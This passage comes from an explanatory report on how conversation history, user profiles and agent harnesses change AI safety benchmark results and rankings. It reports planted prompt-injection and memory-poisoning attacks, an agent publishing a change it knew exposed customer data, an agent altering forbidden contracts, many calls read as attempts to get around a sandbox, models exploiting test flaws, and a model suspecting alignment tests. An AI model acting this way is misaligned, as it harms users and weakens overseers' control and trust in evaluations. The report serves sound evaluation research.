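The conversations in *Lost in Delusion* were live, meaning each chatbot's reply went into the history and the simulated user responded to it. Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer live conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They started three downloadable models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model then played a user who kept pursuing the request.

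They define depth as a message's position after the opening request, so a conversation that reaches depth 101 contains 51 replies from the tested model. Up to depth 11, they followed every branch of a tree in which each message had two possible continuations. For the longer test, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, judged every reply. These are the shares that it called safe:

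| | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical request: GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Medical request: Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Medical request: Gemma 4 26B | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Weapons request: GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Weapons request: Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Weapons request: Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On the medical request, Llama starts 10 points ahead of GPT-OSS and ends 6 points behind. This is weak evidence of a rank reversal, because Llama's starting lead of 100% to 90% is a difference of only two replies. The short test produced 20 first replies per model, two in each of ten runs. On the weapons request, all three models start tied and Llama finishes first.

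Salmani and Lewis say they did not aim to rank the models, and their design gives readers reason not to either. Each model was tested against a copy of itself acting as the user, so the models faced different opponents. A model that is good at keeping up pressure as the user will tend to make itself look less safe as the assistant, and a small model such as Llama 3.2 3B may have had an easier opponent than the others.

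They also don't attribute the decline to length alone. As a conversation continues, the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies all change together. Llama Guard tended to rate the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, so more openly harmful messages can't be the only cause. But a user can still pursue the original goal through messages that look harmless by themselves.

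Replaying a fixed history avoids these problems because every model gets exactly the same text. However, most models then have to continue a conversation that another model wrote. In the Lee experiment, Claude apologized for having failed him, although GPT-5.0 Instant had written the earlier replies. Moore and colleagues warn that a tested model may never reach such a point in a typical conversation of its own. Nicholls and colleagues answer that the situation isn't unrealistic, since a user can continue an old conversation after the provider has replaced the model.

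The two methods can rank models differently. In this invented example, both models are safe unless a shared delusion has developed in the conversation:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which its own replies let a shared delusion develop | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of an unsafe final reply once one has developed | 60% | 40% |
| Unsafe final replies when replaying a delusional history | 60% | 40% |
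| Unsafe final replies in live conversations | 0.10 × 60% = 6% | 0.50 × 40% = 20% |

B looks safer in the replay and A looks safer live. Both results are correct. The replay measures how well each model handles a user who is already deep in a delusion, perhaps because of an earlier chatbot. The live test measures how likely each model is to end up giving an unsafe reply to a user who starts with it, and A does better there because it keeps users from getting that deep into a delusion.

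Live tests also make it hard to tell why one model does better than another. If A does better, its latest reply may have been better, or its earlier replies may have led the user somewhere safer. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison of different instructions for the same chatbot, and suggest replaying frozen histories or generating alternative replies from the same point in a conversation. Earlier replies may have mattered in their tests. With a delusional user, a chatbot that had accepted the user's premises for several turns in a row was less likely to intervene (a correlation of −0.44), while without delusion the correlation was mildly positive (0.26). But a general weakness in some models could explain both the acceptance and the failure to intervene.

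Replay also makes it hard to compare new models with the one that wrote the history. In *DelusionEval*, the original chatbots' replies showed delusional behavior 86.2% of the time, and every tested model did better. But Moore and colleagues had selected those conversations for their bad replies. When they gave the same histories to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. Most of the apparent improvement over the original transcripts can therefore occur without a better model, although the original chat product's system prompt and memory may also have contributed. Comparing GPT-4o's 50.3% with GPT-5.4's 15.6% measures progress more fairly, since both models answered the same histories through the API.

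### What the model and the judge know about the user

Conversation history can also matter because it contains facts about the user. Advice to fast carries little risk for a healthy adult but could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. The model can adapt its answer only if its input mentions the disorder, and the judge can't recognize the danger without the same information.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested these two effects separately. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. Professionals had written profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7.

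In the first study, the models saw only the question, and the researchers changed what the judge knew. In the second, they also added one, three or five facts about the user to the question, so the models wrote new answers. The approximate scores for highly vulnerable users were:

| What the model received | What the judge knew | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | No user profile | 5 |
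| Question only | Full user profile | 3 |
| Question and five facts | Full user profile | almost 4 |

The first change, from 5 to 3, involves no change in the models' behavior, because the judge rated identical answers. The judge applied a stricter standard once it knew who would be following the advice. The second change, from 3 to almost 4, comes from the models, which gave somewhat safer answers when they knew more about the user. (The scores for all three models moved in the same direction in the first study. The figures for the second are Claude's.)

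Even when the question included five facts about the user, a judge with the full profile rated the answers about one point lower than a judge without it. The researchers tried both the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention and those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. The choice made no significant difference, but the two sets were nearly the same. For health questions, they shared 4.5 of the five facts on average.

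For users with low vulnerability, knowing the profile left the scores about the same or raised them by up to a point. As with input length, no single correction would work for every user.

Kempermann and colleagues found that giving the judge a user profile changed the scores of all three models, and they do not report that it changed the models' ranking. But if one evaluator gave the judge a profile and another didn't, their scores for equally good answers could differ by two points on a seven-point scale. The exact numbers are tentative because the researchers did not check the judge against human experts.

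A comparison may also be unfair when the judge has information the model lacks. A low score may mean that the model failed to account for a risk described in its input, or that it was not given the information. The difference hardly matters to a user who might be harmed, but it does matter when comparing a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations with a model tested without memory, because only the chatbot could have used that information.

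A study of real users suggests that their earlier conversations often contain this information. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated these conversations using the scoring rules from *Safe for Whom?*. When it received only the recent messages, it rated 21% to 26% of conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. When it also received a profile built from the user's earlier conversations, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had seemed safe without the profile no longer seemed safe.

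Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also report that the high-risk share rose with successive ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. This may not mean that the newer models are less safe, because the models did not receive the same conversations. People used them in different years and may have trusted the later ones with harder questions. Conversation length could also affect the comparison, because each conversation receives the score of its worst reply. As with repeated attack attempts, more replies mean more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 5% risk, a conversation with three replies has a 14% chance of a high-risk score, and one with ten has a 40% chance. If people had longer conversations with newer models, those models would look less safe even if their individual replies were just as good.

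## Tools and agent software

A chatbot's history consists of messages, while an agent's also includes the results of actions such as reading files and running commands. An agent's mistakes can include deleted folders and emails that have already been sent. The harness, which is the software around the model, determines which actions the agent can take. When one agent does less harm than another, the reason may therefore be the model, the harness, or both.

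### What a harness controls

At the start of a run, the harness sends the model a system prompt, tool descriptions and the user's task. It then checks and carries out each action the model proposes, as in the office-assistant tests of *Boiling the Frog*, until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) define a harness by six parts: the agents, the tools they can call, the resources they can reach, a policy on who may use what, a policy on which information agents may share, and the rules for delegating, confirming and checking work. Two harnesses can run the same model and differ in all six parts.

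Tool descriptions matter because a model can't use a tool properly without knowing its commands. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office software and found that agents without documentation made over a thousand errors by inventing commands.

A comparison of the source code of two harnesses showed that they handle permissions differently. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with many companies' models, blocks all but six shell commands by default. Google's Gemini CLI relies more on a separate safety checker, and if the checker is off or fails to start, every command goes through. A person's approval expires after 30 minutes in OpenClaw but never expires in Gemini CLI, which also has a mode that approves every tool call automatically.

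Automated tests usually run with nobody present to approve an agent's actions. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore turned off the permission checks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the approvals and built-in sandbox in Codex. Their results apply to these products with fewer safeguards than a careful user would keep.

Harnesses also differ in how long they let a model keep trying. After a failed tool call, the model usually sees the error message and can try something else, which gives it more chances to finish the task or do damage. In the same study, every harness had a time limit, but Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, also stopped most tasks after 40 calls to the model.

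Memory can carry a risk from one session into the next. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions where a harness stores information, such as notes and reusable skills, and later gave the agent a harmless task. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the attack succeeded in 25.8% of 279 cases, compared with 1.8% when the researchers cleaned out the stored content before the later task.

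A harness can also lose information that the model needs. Feng and colleagues did not run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex, because each harness discards the other company's hidden reasoning when it sends the conversation back to the model. The model would have had to work without its earlier reasoning at every step.

### Inability that looks like safety

ClawsBench tests six models in four harnesses on 44 tasks, using imitation versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. Twenty are ordinary tasks. The other 24 give the agent an opportunity to do harm, for example by forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. On these 24 tasks, harmful actions receive a negative score and doing nothing scores zero. The unsafe action rate is the share of attempts with a negative score, so an agent that does nothing has an unsafe action rate of zero.

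The researchers varied two additions. The first was a set of skills, which are files that explain how to use each service. The second was a page of instructions with ten rules, five about safety (such as ignoring orders hidden in documents) and five about working thoroughly. All six models ran in OpenClaw, with five attempts at each task:

| | Ordinary tasks finished, neither addition | Unsafe, neither | Ordinary tasks finished, both additions | Unsafe, both |
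|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 63% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 0% | 60% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 4% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 0% | 53% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 39% | 23% |

Without the additions, the models took unsafe actions in only 0% to 4% of the risky tasks, but they also finished almost none of the ordinary ones, and between 39% and 65% of their runs ended within three steps. With both additions, the same models finished 39% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of the risky ones.

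The least capable agents can therefore look the safest. Without the additions, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the most tasks and had the worst unsafe action rate, but its rate was the second best with them. The change in scores is much clearer than the change in ranking, for which the evidence is weak because none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

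The same problem affects native setups. Codex gave GPT-5.4 enough information to finish 30% of the ordinary tasks without either addition, compared with 17% or less for the models in Claude Code and Gemini CLI. These are the unsafe action rates:

| | Neither addition | Both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 10% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 1% | 23% |
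| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI | 0% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 has the same rate in both columns, but that rate is the highest of the four in the first and the lowest in the second. An evaluator who used each company's harness without the additions would have penalized GPT-5.4 because it could do some of the work.

To detect agents that appear safe only because they can't act, Li and colleagues also report how often an agent completes a risky task safely. If the unsafe action rate and the safe completion rate are both 0%, the agent was unable to act. Gemini 3.1 Pro with both additions had an unsafe action rate of 10% and a safe completion rate of 48%, which is much better evidence of care. Readers should still interpret GPT-5.4's low unsafe action rate in OpenClaw with some caution. It abandoned 39 runs there after one of the imitation services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled,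 but continued after the same warning in Codex.

Liu and colleagues provide another example in HarnessAudit, which uses 210 tasks to score how well agents stay within limits on tools, resources and information. Of the seven models run in OpenClaw, Kimi K2.6 had the second-best score, 0.59 out of 1, but the lowest rate of task completion. On a sample of tasks, the researchers also calculated scores at a completion level of at least 80%, and Kimi came sixth with 0.31. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both measures, with 0.77 and 0.76, so its lead doesn't depend on leaving work unfinished.

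### Skills and instructions separately

Comparing agents with both additions to agents with neither can't show what each addition did. For five pairs of model and harness, ClawsBench also has results with only one of them. The table shows unsafe action rates, with the share of ordinary tasks finished in brackets:

| | Neither | Instructions only | Skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% (0%) | 17% (26%) | 18% (22%) | 23% (39%) |
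| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 4% (8%) | 14% (62%) | 18% (55%) | 10% (58%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% (0%) | 15% (58%) | 9% (58%) | 13% (56%) |
| Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 0% (2%) | 13% (27%) | 48% (26%) | 33% (41%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1% (10%) | 15% (59%) | 21% (56%) | 13% (61%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that skills raise the unsafe action rate and that the instructions counteract this. They base the conclusion on the interaction between the two:

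interaction = (both − skills only) − (instructions only − neither)

This gives (33 − 48) − (13 − 0) = −28 points for Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI and −22 for Sonnet in Claude Code. Both results are statistically significant. The other three pairs also have negative values, but they are closer to zero and not statistically significant.

A negative interaction doesn't prove that the instructions made the agents more careful. Either addition alone was enough to get Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet working, so the second had less effect. Their rates for ordinary tasks also show large negative interactions, which don't mean that the instructions counteracted the skills. The instructions alone raised every pair's unsafe action rate by 10 to 17 points, presumably because agents that had done almost nothing began to act.

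The better comparison adds the instructions to agents that already have the skills. This lowered the unsafe action rate for three of the five pairs and raised it by 4 or 5 points for the other two. Where the rate fell, the agents finished more ordinary tasks than before, so a loss of ability can't explain the improvement. The largest fall was 15 points, for Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI. But the researchers wrote the ten rules after studying that pair's failures on 40 of the 44 tasks, so the rules may help less elsewhere.

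The rules could also backfire. In one task, Sonnet in Claude Code saw a legal notice that forbade changes to some contracts. It treated the notice as one of the hidden orders it had been told to ignore, and changed all five contracts.

### Models with equal competence

V3AST-Bench deals with inability by pairing every safety task with a nearly identical harmless one. If the safety task contains a malicious software package, for example, the harmless version requires the same kind of installation without the malicious package. Feng and colleagues tested 11 models in five harnesses, in 51 combinations, on 212 such pairs. Each agent attempted both versions four times. A safety task counts only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts:

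attack success rate = counted tasks with harm in at least one of four attempts / counted tasks

Software determines whether harm occurred, for example by looking for a stolen password in the records of the server that would have received it.

The pairing makes a large difference for weak models. In Mini-SWE-agent, the small Qwen3.5-4B completed the harmless version of 62.3% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded on 97.7% of those. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the figures were 98.6% and 60.8%. Suppose that an evaluator had kept all 212 tasks, and that neither model did any harm on the tasks it wasn't competent to do. Their attack success rates would then have been almost the same:

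Qwen3.5-4B: 0.623 × 0.977 = 61%

GPT-5.6-Sol: 0.986 × 0.608 = 60%

Large differences between models remain after inability is removed. In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol were both competent on 97.2% of the tasks, but attacks succeeded on 24.3% for Qwen and 63.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, a gap of 39.3 points. Neither competence nor the harness can easily explain this gap. Codex is OpenAI's own harness, so a poor fit between model and software should have hurt Qwen more. Qwen's attack success rate was also 28 to 41 points lower in the three other harnesses that ran both models.

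Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they used a Qwen model to adjust the tasks. Software checks leave less room for bias than a judge would, but they don't rule out bias in the choice of tasks. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that models themselves differ in safety.

The same study also contains clear rank reversals. These are the attack success rates of four models, all competent on at least 83% of the tasks in every harness:

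| | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | – | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | – | 56.5% | 57.4% |

GLM-5.3 is 32 points safer than GPT-5.6-Sol in Mini-SWE-agent but 13 points less safe in Codex. The margin of error on these gaps is roughly 9 points, so both are unlikely to be due to chance. GLM was competent on 96.2% of the tasks in both harnesses. The ranking of Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Opus 4.8 also depends on the harness. Qwen is 9 points safer in Mini-SWE-agent and Pi, though this gap is close to the margin of error, and Opus is 12 points safer in Claude Code.

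Codex's instructions may explain part of GLM's poor result there. They tell the agent to keep working until it has fully resolved the request, an instruction that Mini-SWE-agent and Pi don't include. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognized that a change it had been asked to make would expose customers' data. It considered pausing, decided that the harness's rules didn't let it ask for confirmation, and published the change. In another Codex run, Kimi-K3 decided that working independently didn't mean ignoring safety, and stopped. The first run shows how an instruction can lead to harm, but a few runs aren't enough to establish how often that happens. Codex had the highest attack success rate of any harness for five of the nine models that ran in it, so its instructions don't make it the least safe harness for every model.

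### The same model in different harnesses

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, found a larger effect of the harness. They tested six models in three harnesses on 128 cases, each of which combined an ordinary task with a harmful instruction hidden in material that the agent would read. Four of the models ran in all three harnesses, with the following attack success rates:

| | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
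|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2's rate was 4.3 times as high in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It completed 95.3% of the ordinary tasks in OpenClaw and 92.9% in Nanobot, so doing less work does not explain why it was safer in Nanobot. Being unable to complete tasks may explain more of DeepSeek's improvement in Nanobot, where its completion rate fell from 94.5% to 80.0%.

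The models' ranking also changed. MiniMax was 24 points safer than GLM in OpenClaw but 14 points less safe in Nanobot. Kimi came last in all three harnesses, though only narrowly in Hermes.

GLM pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of its runs in OpenClaw and 61.9% in Hermes, yet attacks succeeded more than twice as often in OpenClaw, so recognizing the danger doesn't explain the difference. Bai and colleagues suggest that harnesses differ in how they show the model where information came from and what the user has authorized. They base this on comparisons of individual runs, which they accept can't establish a cause.

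These results are compatible with the steady 28-to-41-point lead that Qwen3.8-Max had over GPT-5.6-Sol, because a harness affects some models much more than others. GLM-5.3's rate in V3AST-Bench varied by 49 points across harnesses, while GPT-5.6-Sol's varied by only 7. A single test can't show whether a model's result in one harness is a good guide to its result in another.

### Shared and native harnesses

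HarnessAudit tested three of its models in both OpenClaw and their developers' own harnesses, which makes it a direct comparison of the shared and native setups. The table gives the scores for staying within limits, where higher is better:

| | Shared harness (OpenClaw) | Native harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) |

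GPT-5.4 went from first to last in the ranking, behind the two Claude models. Liu and colleagues report that Claude Code improved safety and Codex reduced it, but they do not mention this reversal. Their results table gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell how reliable the new ranking is. The paper also gives the best overall score as 0.32 in the text but 0.41 in the table.

ClawsBench tested the same three models in the same harnesses and found no such reversal. With both additions, GPT-5.4, Sonnet and Opus had unsafe action rates of 7%, 13% and 23% in OpenClaw, and 10%, 13% and 23% in their native harnesses.

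The two benchmarks may disagree because they count different things. HarnessAudit records every step outside the limits, even if the final result is harmless, while ClawsBench scores only the final state of the emails, files and messages. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 took many more actions in Codex than in OpenClaw, which gave it more opportunities to overstep. ClawsBench also recorded 1,471 direct calls by GPT-5.4 to the test's internal services in Codex and 25 in OpenClaw. ClawsBench describes these calls as attempts to get around the sandbox, but a call that changes no data doesn't affect the score.

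HarnessSafe is a single study, but its conclusion depends on which measure is used. It covers 328 cases and 12 of the 63 possible pairings of nine models with seven harnesses. Its containment score ranges from 100, if the agent never touches the planted content, to 0, if the attack runs to completion.

| | Containment score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 58.7 | 1.3% |
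| GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code | 39.4 | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 62.3 | 4.0% |

Sonnet is safer on containment when both models use Claude Code, but GPT-5.6-Sol is slightly safer when each uses its own company's harness. Sonnet is safer on attack success in both comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 22.9-point change in GPT-5.6-Sol's containment score to the harness. If Claude Code discarded GPT-5.6-Sol's earlier reasoning, as Feng and colleagues found it does with GPT models, part of that effect may be due to a compatibility problem rather than a difference in safeguards.

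The most extreme changes come from agents built for scientific work. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four GPT models on 50 harmful requests, first without a harness and then in each of five. In one test condition, GPT-5.2's attack success rate was 2% without a harness and between 2% and 72% with one. In another, the ranking of two models changed:

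| | No harness | In one of the harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 60% |

Without a harness, GPT-5.5 was 54 points safer than GPT-5.2, but in this harness it was 24 points less safe. In the other four harnesses, its rate of unsafe responses also rose sharply but stayed below GPT-5.2's. The researchers ran this condition only once and used GPT-5.5 to judge every response, including its own. They don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes.

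### Why a swap does not identify the cause

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *ShellBench* why so many of these studies can't establish a cause. Replacing one harness with another simultaneously changes the prompt, the tools and the software that runs them. If each part could be exchanged separately, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Comparing two complete harnesses covers only two of these, and those two differ in all three parts.

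The explanation for Gemini CLI's poor results in ClawsBench illustrates the difficulty. With the skills but not the instructions, Flash-Lite had an unsafe action rate of 18% in OpenClaw and 48% in Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to Gemini CLI's habit of allowing commands when its safety checker isn't working. This is plausible, since they read the source code of both harnesses. But they didn't run Gemini CLI with a stricter default, and its prompt and tool definitions could also have contributed. Evidence about a specific part comes from changing that part alone, as they did with the skills and instructions and as Zhang and colleagues did with stored content. (Gringras traced the missing answer options in his question-splitting harness in a similar way, by putting the options back.)

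ShellBench found that safety failure rates differed much less between harnesses than between models. Its December 2026 revision covers 19 models, five harnesses and 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, with 84,600 attempts in total. The tasks include safety criteria, such as leaving private details out of a reply. The share of attempts that failed at least one of these criteria ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Averaged over the 18 models that ran in every harness, the share ranged from 16.1% in Codex to 18.1% in Claude Code.

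The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, which maintains one of the five harnesses, but OpenClaw's average of 17.0% was in the middle.

Even these small differences partly reflect attempts that produced no result. ShellBench usually counts a missing result as a failure on every criterion, including safety, so an agent that does nothing scores as unsafe, while in ClawsBench it would score as perfectly safe. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, failed a safety criterion in 26.0% of its attempts in Claude Code and in 10.3% to 13.4% in other harnesses. But 18.9% of its attempts in Claude Code failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues take as a sign that the agent left no result. Without those attempts, its rate would be about (26.0 − 18.9) / (100 − 18.9) = 9%, making Claude Code its safest harness instead of its least safe. Removing such attempts for all the models cuts the gap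 between the best and worst harness from 2.0 points to 0.9.

In ShellBench, scores changed with the harness, but the top of the ranking changed only trivially. Three GPT models each had the lowest failure rate in at least one of the five harnesses, but never by much more than a point. GPT-6 Astra beat Qwen 3.8 Flash by at least 14 points in all five.

Three of the studies tested enough combinations to compare the influence of models and harnesses directly. The table uses only models that ran in every harness counted. For each harness, the gap between models is the difference between its safest and least safe model. For each model, the gap between harnesses is the difference between its best and worst harness. The figures are the medians of these gaps, in percentage points:

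| | Models | Harnesses | Gap between models | Gap between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3AST-Bench | 11 | 3 | 75.7 | 8.3 |
| HarnessRisk | 4 | 3 | 49.7 | 26.9 |
| ShellBench | 18 | 5 | 18.6 | 3.0 |

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of harness in all three studies. The comparison somewhat favors finding a larger effect for models, because each study has more models than harnesses and a larger group tends to have a wider range. V3AST-Bench also includes a very small and unsafe model, and its figures here leave out Codex and Claude Code, where some of the largest harness effects appeared.

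A harness with a modest average effect can still determine which of two models looks safer, especially if each model runs in a different harness. Qwen3.8-Max was safer than GLM-5.3 in all five of V3AST-Bench's harnesses, by 9 to 53 points. But if an evaluator had tested Qwen in Claude Code and GLM in Mini-SWE-agent, GLM would have looked safer, with an attack success rate of 28.4% against Qwen's 33.3%.

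## How to design a fair comparison

Whether a comparison is fair depends on the claim it has to support, so the evaluator should decide on the claim before choosing the setup. For example, testing Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code and GLM-5.3 in Mini-SWE-agent would be a poor way to compare the two models, but a sensible test for a company that had to choose between those two combinations of model and agent software.

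### Matching the setup to the claim

In its 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes three claims and recommends a different setup for each:

| Claim | Setup | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task when the test draws out its best | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget for that system | Harness, tools, budget, cost, time, and why the setup is a credible test of the ability |
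| One system does better than another in a shared setup | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| A system's safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack for that attacker | The behavior at issue, the safeguards tested, the method of attack, the harness and the budget |

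If each system runs in its own optimized setup, OpenAI wants the evaluator to label the result a system-to-system comparison. A shared setup can hide a system's abilities. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant context as a session grows longer, so a shared harness without compaction would have understated its ability. But a shared setup lets readers compare scores across models. METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, retested models after moving its tests to new software so that the move wouldn't look like a change in the models.

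OpenAI has an interest in these rules because outside evaluators compare its models with its competitors'. It suggests its own Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents and asks anyone who measures its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. Using Codex can favor OpenAI's models. In V3AST-Bench, it was the only harness in which GPT-5.6-Sol looked safer than GLM-5.3. A fixed set of several harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, is a better choice when one of the competitors owns the obvious shared harness. OpenAI also has conflicting incentives, because a strong setup makes a model look more capable to customers but more dangerous to regulators.

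OpenAI leaves open how evaluators should test propensity, which is how a model tends to behave when nobody is trying to draw out its best performance or break its safeguards. Much of the evidence on sycophancy and delusions is about propensity.

### What official bodies recommend

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft's principles include comparability across models and relevance to real use. NIST warns that giving a model internet access is a particularly consequential choice because the model may look up the answers. It wants evaluators to report the uncertainty of each score and to avoid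 claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured.

The draft includes checks of how sensitive a score is to prompt wording. NIST acknowledges that the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment, although both can shift results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to go further and have evaluators systematically vary the prompts and environment and repeat each task. In their own tests of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that agents often coped with technical failures, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone merely reworded the instructions.

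The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and usefully separates producing answers from scoring them. Evaluators should always score every model with the same criteria and graders. But they may adapt prompts and settings to each model if the aim is to find out what it can do, because a badly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. The Network also wants evaluators to document the provider, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning and whether safeguards were on.

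These documents give little direct help with safety comparisons. NIST's draft covers agents but concentrates on capabilities. The Network's guidance excludes tests of agents, propensity and safeguards (even automated tests of refusal), though it notes that many of its practices also suit agents. It also mentions a broader requirement in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is that evaluations demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Of these, unequal test conditions most often violate internal validity, because it concerns whether the supposed cause produced the result.

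In August 2026, NIST proposed a four-stage method for organizations to build their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in November, invites comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people carry out a task.

### A protocol in eight steps

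The official guidance and the failures described in earlier sections suggest the following procedure.

1. State the claim in a sentence that names the models, the users, the behavior and the smallest difference that would matter. "A is safer than B" is too vague to test. "A gives fewer unsafe replies than B to adults who ask for medical advice late in a long conversation" is testable.

2. List the conditions that could affect the score, including input length, history, prompt format, system prompt, tools, filters, number of attempts and judge. Decide which to hold fixed, which to vary and which to sample, and record the decisions before seeing any results.

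3. Choose a shared setup that suits the claim. The requirements for comparable attack success rates apply here, so the evaluator needs to define the attacker and what counts as success.

4. Test native setups as a separate comparison with its own table. If the evaluator adapts prompts to each model, every model should get the same effort. The Network warns against tuning prompts on the items used for the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

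5. Run every model on the same items in every chosen condition. For conversations, replay fixed histories if the claim is about the next reply, and use live ones if it is about where the model leads the user.

6. Give each risky task a harmless twin that demands the same skills, and report how often each model completes it. Otherwise an agent that can't do the work will look safe.

7. Log which model answered and the exact text it received, after the harness had finished assembling it. Keep the judge's input and output too.

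8. Report the result in each condition before any average.

The exact text sent to the model matters because it can differ from the intended prompt without any error message. Li and colleagues' faulty harness in *SafetyRepro* cut the question off the end of long prompts, and Gringras's question-splitting harness dropped the answer options. A log of the intended settings would not have revealed either error. The Network recommends also recording the model version, the provider and the version of the test code, and checking early results against published scores in case the provider is serving a degraded copy of the model.

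Evaluators should also read a sample of the transcripts. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and one model may recognize it more often than another even when the prompts are identical. In an evaluation of GPT-5.5 cited by OpenAI, Apollo Research told the model that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. The model still answered correctly, so the awareness had no visible effect on its score there. Evaluators should report such signs separately for each model they compare.

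### Two models in eight cells

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A or model B is safer as an assistant, and whether the answer depends on the conversation history or on tools. Two models, two history lengths and two tool settings make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells. In this invented example, both models get the same 520 requests in every cell, and the table shows the share of safe responses:

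| | Short history, no tools | Long history, no tools | Short history, tools | Long history, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
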